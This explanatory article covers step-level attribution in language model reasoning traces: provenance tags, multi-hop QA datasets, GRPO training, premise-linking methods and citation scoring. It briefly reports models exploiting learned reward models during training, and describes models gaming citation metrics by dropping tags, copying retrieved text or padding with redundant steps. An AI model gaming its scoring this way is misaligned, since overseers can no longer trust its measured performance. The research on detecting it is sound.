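# Step-level attribution in language model reasoning

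## Reasoning traces, sources and unsupported claims

Current language models often write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer a question. In step-level attribution, the model tags each step with its source, which may be a passage in its input, an earlier step, or its own memory. This provenance tag may be a passage number, a quoted span, or a plain label such as "memory". The tags let a reader check a long argument one step at a time.

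### Chain-of-thought and reasoning models

Written-out reasoning became common practice after *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed how easily a model could produce it. The prompt gave a model eight worked examples, with each step spelled out, and then a new question. The model wrote its own steps, a "chain of thought", before the answer. This more than doubled the success rate of the largest models on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The gain disappeared when the reasoning came after the answer. Later work found that the examples were optional. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the phrase "Let's think step by step" is enough to make a model write out its steps.

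Wei and colleagues also read 50 traces that ended in a correct answer and 50 that ended in a wrong one. Of the traces with correct answers, 48 were sound throughout and two reached the right number by coincidence. A little under half of the traces with wrong answers contained only a minor error. Readers can check arithmetic this way with only the question, because a wrong sum is visible in the trace, but to catch a wrong birthplace they need a document to compare it with.

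In 2022 the benefit appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets), and smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps. That threshold has since fallen. Developers now train reasoning models to produce a trace without any prompting. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such training run. The first version, R1-Zero, had to put its reasoning between two markers and its answer after them. Training rewarded it for a correct answer and for following the format, regardless of what the reasoning contained. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then used the finished model's output to train much smaller models. Most research on step-level attribution also uses small open models, with about 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

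### A question with two sources

Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *REFACT*, a paper on training models to quote evidence as they reason, give a question that needs two facts from two places. Which body of water is near George Mills' place of birth? The model receives several passages, among them one on a pond in Massachusetts and one on a species of pondweed. Only two matter. According to the first, Mills, a footballer, was born in Deptford. According to the second, Deptford is an area on the south bank of the River Thames. A plain chain-of-thought might run like this:

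> George Mills was born in Deptford. Deptford lies on the south bank of the River Thames. So the body of water near his birthplace is the River Thames.

With a tag on each step, the same reasoning becomes:

> Step 1. George Mills was born in Deptford. *(Source: passage 1)*
>
> Step 2. Deptford lies on the south bank of the River Thames. *(Source: passage 2)*
>
> Step 3. The body of water near his birthplace is the River Thames. *(Source: steps 1 and 2)*

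The wording of the reasoning has hardly changed, but each step now has a tag naming its source, which a reader can check by opening passage 1 or passage 2. The third step adds no new fact, so its tag refers to the other two steps. The model generates the tags along with the rest of the trace, so they can be wrong.

When Jin and colleagues asked a Qwen3 model (a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba) the question without further training, it found both facts and identified the Thames. It then considered other waters around Deptford and finally answered "Deptford Creek". The creek also seems to come from the Deptford passage. If so, this trace would have passed a check of each factual step against its source, although its answer does not match the dataset's, because such a check measures support rather than accuracy.

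### Context and memory

A model can get a fact from its context or from its parametric knowledge. The context is the text in its input, including any passages. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from its weights alone. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the Summer Olympics. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host city, which is out of date but matches what the model learned. In another example, the input contains a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars. The user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers "Paris", which is true but contradicts the document.

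Jin and colleagues measured such conflicts with ConFiQA, a test whose passages deliberately contradict well-known facts. On its single-hop questions, which need just one fact, the untrained Qwen3-4B gave the remembered answer instead of the passage's in 17.1% of cases, and Qwen3-8B did so in 20.8%. Both models are small (4 and 8 billion parameters), and larger ones may behave differently.

The problem is harder to see when the model's memory and the context agree. A model that learned London geography in training could write "Deptford lies on the south bank of the River Thames" without using passage 2, and the sentence would look the same.

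### False claims and unsupported claims

Content that a model invents is usually called "hallucination", a term researchers use in at least two senses. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines it relative to the source. A summary hallucinates if any part of it lacks support in the input document, though paraphrases and valid inferences are allowed. In one example, an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London didn't give the year of the election, and a model's summary correctly added "2016". The paper calls this a factual hallucination because the year is true but absent from the source.

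"On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization" (2020) accepts information that is not in the source article if it makes a better summary. However, more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries contained hallucinated content, and over 90% of the content that did not come from the article was wrong. These rates are for 2020 models, but the distinction between unsupported and false content still holds.

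Other writers draw the lines elsewhere. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) counts conflict with world knowledge as one type of hallucination and unfaithfulness to the input as another. Bang and colleagues want factual error kept out of the term altogether, and they measure hallucination against the input or the training data. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the overlapping schemes as a sign that the field is still working out its definitions. For attributed reasoning the narrower notion of an unsupported claim is more useful. This is a claim that the cited sources neither state nor imply, whether or not it is true. Truth and support then vary independently:

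| | The source states or implies it | The source neither states nor implies it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Mills was born in Deptford. | The Thames flows into the North Sea. |
| **False** | The 2024 Olympics took place on Mars (with the Mars document as source). | Mills was born in Leeds. |

Checking against sources catches the right-hand column. It cannot catch a false document, and it will flag some true statements.

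### Retrieval and the first citations

This kind of checking needs a source, which a search engine supplies in many systems. In retrieval-augmented generation, a retrieval model searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the language model's input. The language model is not forced to use these passages in its answer, and Jin and colleagues point out that the link between any one reasoning step and its evidence usually stays implicit.

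Early methods attached citations to answers. Jin and colleagues mention work from 2022 that trained models to support an answer with a verified quotation, and a 2023 method, RARR, that searches for evidence after the model finishes its response and corrects what the evidence does not support. Later systems put the sources in the trace, as document numbers or restated facts. This helps with the Mills question, where a citation on the finished answer would most naturally point to the Deptford passage, which establishes that Deptford is on the Thames, but the reader would still have to find out what Deptford has to do with George Mills.

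### Multi-hop questions and their marked evidence

The Mills question is a multi-hop question, meaning that no single passage can answer it. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) explains that the number of hops is the number of contexts a reader needs, not the number of inferences. This question therefore has two hops, even though the tagged trace has three steps. Deptford is the bridge entity, the item that links one passage to the next.

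Three datasets of such questions supply much of the training and testing material. All three draw on Wikipedia and mix the relevant passages with distractors.

| Dataset | Built by | Questions | Paragraphs per question | What the dataset marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Yang and colleagues | 112,779 | 10 | Supporting sentences |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Ho and colleagues | 192,606 | 10 | Supporting sentences, and the facts as triples |
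| MuSiQue | Trivedi and colleagues | 24,814 | 20 | Supporting paragraphs, sub-questions and their answers |

To build HotpotQA, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers pairs of paragraphs and asked them to write questions that could only be answered using both. The workers also marked the supporting facts, which are the sentences that determined the answer. One question about the rock band Mother Love Bone has five supporting facts across two paragraphs.

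A list of sentences does not show how the facts fit together, so *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) adds the path from question to answer. For a question about the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter, the dataset records that the 7th Earl's father was the 6th Earl, and that the 6th Earl's father was the 5th. The drawback of such neat paths is that the questions come from templates.

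In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) raised a more serious problem, that models could often skip a hop. For example, a HotpotQA question asks about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. Only one person in the supplied paragraphs is known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without identifying the author. If a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, independently, it completes *k* hops with probability at most *p*^*k*. At *p* = 0.9 and four hops that is about 66%, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time is more accurate. To limit such shortcuts, Trivedi and colleagues built their questions by chaining single-hop ones. They deleted the earlier answer from each later sub-question and discarded those that a trained model could still solve. Shortcuts matter for step-level attribution because a trace may contain a correctly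 tagged first step that played no part in finding the answer.

These annotations make step-level training practical because a program can compare the passages a trace cites with the passages the question needs, without anyone reading the trace. The annotations seem fairly reliable. People who tackled a sample of MuSiQue questions picked out the marked paragraphs with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and surplus choices) of 93.9 out of 100. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) notes that MuSiQue's annotations are coarser than HotpotQA's, marking whole passages rather than sentences. The datasets remain in use. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trains on MuSiQue's sub-questions, and *ConRAG* (2026) uses both MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA.

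Their age is a weakness, though. Trivedi and colleagues screened out many questions that 2021 models could answer without a passage. Bang and colleagues assume that most advanced models have Wikipedia in their training data, so a current model has probably memorized many of the answers.

### Two ways to train a model

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects questions with finished traces and adjusts the model's weights so that each next token of the example becomes more probable. People or a stronger model can write the traces, or the developer can keep the best of a model's own attempts. DeepSeek used the last method for one stage of R1, which used about 800,000 samples according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), some of them unrelated to reasoning. To teach attribution, the developer uses example traces that already contain tags. A model can learn the format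 quite quickly this way, but learning to choose the right source is harder because a wrong passage number is one token among hundreds and the training procedure gives it no special weight.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of traces from the model for the same question, scores each one, and compares each score with the group's average. Trace *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, receives the advantage *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens of above-average traces more probable and those of below-average traces less so, with limits on how far the model can move in one update and how far it can drift from a reference copy. Suppose four traces attempt the Mills question, and only one ends at the Thames, the correct answer. If correct traces get a reward of 1 and the others 0, the mean is 0.25 and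 the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct trace gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. If all four were correct, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves memory because it doesn't need the second model that PPO, an older method, trains to estimate how well an attempt should score. DeepSeekMath used 64 traces per question, R1 used 16, and Jin and colleagues used 4 and left out the division by the standard deviation.

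An outcome reward scores only the final answer, and GRPO then gives every token in the trace the same advantage. A trace that invented a birthplace for Mills in Greenwich, which is also on the Thames, would still reach the right answer, and the invented step would earn full credit. A process reward scores each step separately. In DeepSeekMath's experiments with a model of 1.3 billion parameters, process rewards gave better results in mathematics than outcome rewards. For R1, however, DeepSeek chose not to use learned scoring models of either kind on reasoning tasks, because it had found that the model learned to exploit them during large-scale training. If the supporting facts are marked, cited passage numbers can be compared with a list, without a learned judge. This can confirm that the trace cites the right passage, but not that the step agrees with it.

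## What it means to attribute a reasoning step

A provenance tag links one step of a reasoning trace to a set of sources, which amounts to claiming that those sources support the step. The usual test of such a claim comes from research on ordinary generated text. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, call a statement *s* attributable to a set of source parts *P* if a generic reader would agree, at a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*". The source need not contain the statement word for word. A paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968 supports the statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out.

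The statement has to make sense by itself. Nobody can check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who and when, so Rashkin and colleagues apply the test to a paraphrase that fills in the missing context. Reasoning traces contain many such statements. For example, "So it's the Thames" has to be rewritten as "The body of water near George Mills' birthplace is the River Thames" before a reader can compare it with a source.

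When a model tags a claim with a citation, it only asserts that the two are linked. The model may cite a passage that does not support the claim, or leave out one that does. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the records that AI agents leave as they work, calls such a citation a "declared" link and ranks it as the weakest kind.

### Kinds of source and forms of tag

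| Source | Example of a tag | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied passage | "passage 2", or a quoted sentence | Whether the passage supports the step |
| Earlier step | "steps 1 and 2" | Whether the step follows from them |
| Tool output | "result of search 3" | Whether the output supports the step, if a record of it survives |
| Parametric knowledge | "memory" | Nothing in the input; the reader needs an outside source |
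| Training document | A link to a page in the training data | Whether the page supports the step and, separately, whether it influenced the model |

The "memory" label is the odd one out, because it names an origin and offers no support. A reader who accepts that a step came from the model's weights still has no reason to believe it. (Agents may also save notes between sessions, which developers call memory too, but those are texts that a reader can open.)

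Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, point out that researchers use "attribution" to mean both finding a source that supports an output and finding the training data that influenced it. Methods for finding influential training data can flag documents whose content is unrelated to the output. A tag in a reasoning trace normally means that a source supports the output, but readers may well take it to mean that the source is training data that influenced the output.

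Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers and found that 91% put citations in the final response. In-line markers were the most common form, at 62%, and others included verbatim quotes, separate reference lists and coloured highlighting. Most studies cited whole documents or paragraphs, and only 12% cited single sentences. The survey covers papers found in a February 2025 search, so it misses later work on reasoning traces. The form of citation also matters in reasoning traces, because a passage number is short but leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence, while a quote shows it at once.

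*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a format for reasoning traces in which each step consists of a single claim, the identifiers of the text spans it cites, and optionally a confidence level. A verifier then labels each claim as entailed, contradicted, not in context or unverifiable, and another program derives the answer from the verified steps alone.

Some reasoning steps need no source. In *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with files on a personal computer, any annotated step that reports file content, combines sources, computes something or contributes directly to the answer must cite evidence. Only high-level planning steps may omit it. The share of steps that need no source can be large. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) split 13 long traces into 2,030 sentences and found a checkable claim in only 1,171 of them.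 The others were remarks such as "Let us consider this approach".

### Attribution steps and inference steps

Among the steps that do make a claim, some bring in a fact and others draw a conclusion. The most detailed protocol for telling them apart comes from REVEAL, a dataset of 1,002 chain-of-thought answers that Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. Three language models wrote the answers, to questions about general knowledge, sport and rough numerical estimates, among others. Human annotators then worked through the 3,360 steps one at a time:

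1. They marked whether the step was relevant to the question. An irrelevant step did not count against the answer.
2. They marked its type: an attribution step, which contains knowledge that someone should verify against an outside source; a logical step, which follows from earlier steps; or both. (A logical step is an inference step in the vocabulary used here.)
3. They compared each attribution step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs, one after another, and labelled it fully attributable, partially attributable, contradictory or unsupported.
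4. They marked each logical step correct if it followed from the question and the steps before it. After an incorrect logical step, the correctness of later ones was undefined.

Annotators judged facts and logic in separate tasks, often with different people assigned to each, because the two kinds of judgement interfered with each other. Those judging logic had to assume that every stated fact was true. For example, one trace gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and California's as 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The Texas figure is wrong, but the conclusion counts as logically correct.

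Most of the problems were on the factual side. Of the logical steps, 87.5% were correct, whereas only 43.8% of the attribution steps were fully attributable. More than three-quarters of the answers contained at least one step without full support, and 18.5% contained a logical mistake. Automatic verifiers, by contrast, had more difficulty with logic than with attribution. The three models, from 2022 and early 2023, wrote without any documents, so these figures describe unaided recall and don't show how often a model errs when it has passages to cite.

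The labels are less reliable than the protocol suggests. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic. Jacovi and colleagues moved 18% of the answers to a separate set because at least one step in each had no label that three of the five annotators shared.

### Premise links

REVEAL's logic label asks whether a step follows from everything before it. A tag such as "steps 1 and 2" is more specific, and Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, give an exact account of what it should contain. The premises *P*ᵢ of a step *s*ᵢ are a subset of the earlier steps that meets two conditions. Write *F* = 1 when a reader can verify a step from the material given, and *F* = 0 otherwise. Then:

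- *F*(*s*ᵢ | *P*ᵢ) = 1, so the premises are sufficient.
- *F*(*s*ᵢ | *P*ᵢ without *s*ⱼ) = 0 for every *s*ⱼ in *P*ᵢ, so each premise is necessary.

In the Mills trace, the premises of step 3 are steps 1 and 2. If either is removed, the conclusion about the Thames can no longer be checked. Linking each step to its premises turns the trace into a graph, called a premise-augmented reasoning chain (PARC).

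The definition does not pick out a single set of premises when a trace repeats a result. If two earlier steps give the same result, a later step that uses it has two correct sets of premises, because either earlier step is sufficient and neither is necessary when the other is included. Long traces often restate results, and a score based on one reference set would mark the other as a mistake. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), another scheme for linking steps, gives restatement its own label.

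PARC finds errors in three stages. A language model first lists the premises of each step. It then checks each step in isolation for mathematical mistakes, and against its premises alone for logical consistency. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and premises and marks an "accumulation error" wherever a step is sound but at least one of its premises is not.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how such an error arises. A problem states that *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5, which makes *x* = 14. The trace miscopies the fraction as 3/5. It then derives 5*x* = 9*x* − 20, where the last number should be 21. The final step, *x* = 5, follows correctly from this wrong equation.

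Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on solutions to math problems from four datasets. Some solutions were correct, some were incorrect, and some were correct solutions into which OpenAI's GPT-4o had inserted mistakes. Another OpenAI model, o1-preview, supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found problems with four of the premise labels and five of the error labels.

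Larger models were good at finding premises. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, recovered over 96% of them on every dataset, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 recovered about 60 to 73%. Missing a premise is worse than including an extra one, because the step can't be checked without it. Asking about each pair of steps separately gave worse results than asking for the whole list of premises at once, because the models also marked steps that mattered only indirectly. It also took many more queries.

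Models classified steps more accurately when they saw only the premises than when they saw the full trace. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 81.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 68.5% to 79.8% for GPT-4o. The biggest change was in accumulation errors. In wrong GSM8K solutions, Llama 3.1 70B recognised 12% of them from the full trace and 57.5% with PARC. Part of this gain probably has little to do with the narrower view, because under PARC the program, not the model, identifies accumulation errors from the links. PARC also raised more false alarms. On correct solutions to the harder MATH problems, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9%, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did worse on MATH overall.

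ARES, a method by You et al., is stricter. It checks each step only against claims that have already passed, so the step to *x* = 5 fails because nothing sound implies it. When a claim is doubtful, ARES samples many versions of the trace, keeps the claim in some and drops it from others, and averages the results. On long artificial chains, ARES reached an F1 score of 90.3%, 27.6 points above earlier methods. On PRMBench, a test of step-by-step error detection, it did no better than a model that judged the whole chain.

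Premise links suit mathematics because the question usually supplies all the facts. Other traces bring in facts from outside the question. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that states that the Hubble telescope was launched in 1992 (it was 1990) and then subtracts 1992 from 2025. The subtraction follows from its premise, so only a fact-check can find the error. Their system, ReasonDiag, therefore combines PARC's links with a web search and a formal logic checker. On the 13 long traces, it caught 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. GPT-5 with a simple prompt caught 66% of the faulty sentences, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were faulty.

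### Four properties behind "grounded"

People often call a step "grounded" without saying whether they mean that it is true, that the cited source supports it, that the model relied on that source, or that its inference is valid. A step can lack any one of these properties and still have the other three.

| What fails | Step and tag | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The capital of France is Tokyo. *(Source: a passage that states this)* | The model used the passage and reported it correctly, but the passage is false. |
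| Support | The Thames flows into the North Sea. *(Source: passage 2)* | Passage 2 prompted the remark, but it only places Deptford on the Thames. |
| Reliance | The capital of France is Paris. *(Source: a passage that states this)* | The model answered from memory and attached the passage afterwards. |
| Validity | Mills was a footballer, so he was born in Deptford. *(Source: passage 1)* | Passage 1 contains both facts, but the second does not follow from the first. |

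When an inference step's tag names only earlier steps, support and validity are the same. In other cases, the four properties need different checks. A reader can judge support by comparing the step with its source and validity by reading the argument, but truth depends on facts outside the documents.

Whether a step relied on a source depends on how the model produced the step, and the text may not show this. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov et al., 2026) illustrates this with a model that answers "Paris" whether its document is about France or Canada. The model then names the document as its source in the first case and its own knowledge in the second. To find out what a step depended on, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing the source and running the model again. REVEAL's labels cannot show what a step relied on, because the models were not given its Wikipedia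 paragraphs.

Wang and colleagues distinguish support from influence because a tool's output can change an agent's decision without justifying it, and a false note in an agent's memory can trigger an action without supporting it.

### Hard cases

A single step can both state a fact and draw a conclusion, as in "Deptford is on the Thames, so Mills was born near the river." Under REVEAL's rule, annotators judge such a step twice, once for its logic, assuming the facts are right, and once for its facts, assuming the logic is right. This tells them which part failed, which a single label could not. Only about 1% of REVEAL's steps were of this kind, probably because its prompts encouraged short, separate sentences. For denser prose, Jacovi and colleagues expect that a checker would first have to split sentences into single claims, and each claim could then have its own tag.

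A claim may need two passages to support it. One example in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) asks for the official languages of the politician Mohammad Najibullah's country. One source identifies Najibullah as a president of Afghanistan, and another gives Pashto and Dari as the country's official languages, so the answer depends on both. Rashkin and colleagues' definition allows for this because *P* is a set. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) gives annotators a practical version of the definition, asking them to imagine all the cited pages merged into one and judge whether that page fully supports the statement. A check that takes one passage at a time, as REVEAL's does, can reject a well-supported claim.

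A model could pass the merged-page test by citing everything. *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification* (2024) therefore looks for the smallest set of sentences that fully supports a claim, much as PARC does for premises.

How much a reader may fill in when checking a step against its source is partly a matter of convention. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 steps that their annotators had found unsupported. Nineteen were false. Of the 21 true ones, 13 came with a relevant paragraph but needed further reasoning or background knowledge, such as which football clubs play in Spain's La Liga or what "ACM" stands for. World knowledge was also the most common complication in the attribution steps on which annotators disagreed, at about 26%. Rashkin and colleagues tell annotators to assume nothing beyond the text, yet even their Harrison example requires the reader to see that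 "his debut solo album" means Harrison's. Step-level attribution, unlike a citation on a finished answer, lets the model write the background fact as a separate step and tag it "memory", so the reader can see what the documents did not supply.

**A claim that something is absent.** A model may write "None of the passages gives the date of the match". No single passage can support this, because the date might be in another one. The necessary and sufficient source is the whole collection, and a tag that names anything less is wrong even if the claim is true. A reader can check this claim when there are only ten supplied passages. "No record of the match exists" is harder to check, because a search that finds nothing may have missed the record. REVEAL's "unsupported" label has the same limit. It means that up to three retrieved paragraphs did not settle the claim, and in six of the 21 true cases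 the search had returned irrelevant text. ReasonDiag flags a step as a factual error when it finds no sources or conflicting ones, which favours catching errors over avoiding false alarms.

**A step can accurately report a false source.** The step about Tokyo is fully attributable by Rashkin and colleagues' definition, which leaves the quality of the source to a separate evaluation. This is reasonable as long as readers take the tag to mean "according to this passage", but that qualification is easy to lose in later steps. Suppose a supplied document gave the wrong population for Texas. The step that copies the figure would be fully supported, and the comparison with California would be valid. The answer "Texas" would then be wrong even though it passed every check of support and logic.

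## How support for a step is scored

Most traces mix well-supported steps with badly tagged and untagged ones. A developer has to turn that mixture into a number to compare two traces or to reward one in training. Citation recall measures the share of claims needing a source that got adequate support, and citation precision measures the share of citations that were of any use.

- citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ claims that need a source
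- citation precision = citations that bear on their claim ÷ all citations
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve benchmarks for systems that write research reports, eight of which use both precision and recall.

Differences in how precision and recall are defined change the scores. Hwang and colleagues count a citation towards precision even if it only partly supports its claim, but they require full support for recall. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) gives half a point of recall for partial support. It also judges all the chunks of text cited for a statement together, so cutting a document into smaller chunks doesn't by itself change recall. Precision counts each chunk separately, so it is risky to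 compare the precision of a system that cites sentences with that of one that cites pages.

### Scoring one claim at a time

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, give a definition that also covers claims without a citation. DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter model that searches for documents and writes long reports, and part of its training reward came from the quality of its citations. The scoring goes as follows:

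1. Split the report into claims and list the passages that each claim *c* cites.
2. If *c* has citations, join the cited passages into one text and ask a language model, acting as judge, how well that text supports *c*. The recall *r*(*c*) is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.
3. Ask the judge whether the joined text is relevant to *c*. The precision *p*(*c*) is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't.
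4. If *c* has no citation, ask the judge whether it needs one. NeedCite(*c*) is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Then *r*(*c*) = 1 − NeedCite(*c*), and *p*(*c*) = 1 either way.
5. Compute *f*(*c*) = 2*r*(*c*)*p*(*c*) / (*r*(*c*) + *p*(*c*)), or 0 if both are 0, and average it over all the claims.

This average makes up 60% of the citation reward. The other 40% is the share of cited identifiers that match a passage the model retrieved, which penalises invented identifiers.

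The rule for uncited claims suits reasoning traces, where many sentences need no source. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reuses the scheme and prints the instructions given to the judge. Under these instructions, a sentence needs a citation if it introduces a concrete fact, a number, a comparison or an attribution, but not if it is a transition, a restatement of the question or a summary of claims already cited. The instructions are looser than the labels suggest, because a statement counts as "fully supported" if most of its information comes from the source.

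An inference step that needs no citation gets full marks whether or not it is valid, because the formula doesn't check the logic. A judge might also demand an unnecessary citation for "Texas has more people than California" because it is a comparison, even when the two steps before it cite sources for both populations.

### Marked passages and unsupported steps

If a dataset marks the supporting facts, a program can compare the passages a trace cites with the marked passages, so no judge is needed. Supporting-fact precision is the share of cited passages that are marked, and supporting-fact recall is the share of marked passages that are cited. Some researchers combine this result with the answer score. *Compiled Memory* (2026), which tests a method for improving an agent's instructions, multiplies the answer F1 by the supporting-fact F1. An early version of the method had improved the answers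 but worsened the choice of supporting facts. In *XHotpotQA* (2026), a cross-lingual benchmark of multi-hop questions, the best system scored 51.6 on answers and 40.5 on the joint measure.

*XHotpotQA* also notes that the marked facts are not exhaustive, so a trace that follows a different, equally valid route can score lower. Because the comparison ignores the content of the steps, swapping the tags on the first two steps of the George Mills trace would not change its score.

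The rate of unsupported steps works the other way round and ignores the tags:

- rate of unsupported steps = steps with at least one unsupported claim ÷ all steps in the trace

For this measure, a judge compares each step with everything the model was given.

### Five steps, scored

Suppose a model answers the Mills question in five steps. It needs only passages 1 and 2. Passage 4 is the one on pondweed, and no passage mentions a dockyard or the North Sea.

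> Step 1. George Mills was born in Deptford. *(Source: passage 1)*
>
> Step 2. Deptford lies on the south bank of the River Thames. *(Source: passages 2 and 4)*
>
> Step 3. Deptford is on the Thames and once had a royal dockyard. *(Source: passage 2)*
>
> Step 4. The Thames flows into the North Sea. *(No source)*
>
> Step 5. The body of water near his birthplace is the River Thames. *(Source: steps 1 and 2)*

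Every statement in the trace is true. Under the DR Tulu rules, step 5 counts as uncited because its tag doesn't cite a passage, and the step doesn't need one.

| Step | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 (no support for the dockyard) | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0 (needs a source) | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 (needs no source) | 1 | 1 |

The average F1 is 0.73. The pondweed passage does not lower the trace's score, because the judge evaluates passages 2 and 4 as one text, and that text is relevant. The passage does lower ordinary citation precision, because only three of the four citations are relevant to their claims.

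Now suppose the model writes exactly the same sentences but keeps only the tag on step 1.

| Measure | All tags | Only step 1 tagged |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 3/4 = 75% | 1/1 = 100% |
| Citation recall | 2/4 = 50% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Citation F1 | 60% | 40% |
| Average claim F1, as Shao and colleagues define it | 73% | 40% |
| Supporting-fact precision | 2/3 = 67% | 1/1 = 100% |
| Supporting-fact recall | 2/2 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% |
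| Supporting-fact F1 | 80% | 67% |
| Unsupported steps | 2/5 = 40% | 2/5 = 40% |

Precision reaches 100%, but the reader now has less to check. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) measured the same effect in a small research agent. A filter that acted on weakly supported claims raised citation precision from 0.698 to 0.770, but recall, here the share of relevant papers that the agent cited, fell from 0.385 to 0.267. The filter also raised the brief's faithfulness score from 0.437 to 0.689, but the precision figure alone would not have shown the drop in recall.

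Removing tags doesn't change the rate of unsupported steps, but a model can lower the rate by adding redundant steps. In the example, restating step 1 five times would lower it from 40% to 20% without removing either unsupported claim.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, multiply F1 by coverage, the share of checkable sentences that have a citation, to account for sparse citing. They first split each cited sentence into single facts, and each fact keeps its sentence's citations. The cited steps of the fully tagged trace contain four facts, because step 3 contains two. Three of the four facts have full support, and three of the five fact-citation pairs are relevant, which gives an F1 of 67%. Coverage is 75%, so the score is 50%. With only step 1 tagged, F1 is 100% but coverage is 25%, so the score is 25%.

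Zhu and colleagues instead add a small bonus for using up to six different valid sources. This discourages sparse citing, but it might also encourage a model to cite six sources when two would be enough. Models can also inflate precision by copying retrieved text word for word, which Shao and colleagues mention. To counter this, they have a language model write penalties during training when it spots such habits.

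### Who decides whether a source supports a step

Apart from the comparison of lists, all these measures depend on a person's or model's judgement of support. The option that takes the least compute is an entailment model, a classifier that scores from 0 to 1 whether a source text implies a claim. Jacovi and colleagues tested one with 11 billion parameters on REVEAL, alongside four general-purpose language models and a fact-checking pipeline. The results are in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for acceptable and unacceptable steps.

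| Verifier | Attribution steps | Inference steps |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model (T5) | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| PaLM 2 | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2 | 65.2 | 59.4 |

All five did worse on inference steps. The general-purpose models tended to accept invalid inferences, while the entailment model tended to reject valid ones. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that training on simple factual claims had not prepared the entailment model for complex logic. The language models date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

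The same experiment also supports judging one step at a time. PaLM 2 had a macro-F1 of 61.9 when it judged a whole chain of thought at once, and 76.4 when a program combined its judgments of the separate steps. For GPT-3 the difference was larger, 35.6 against 71.9.

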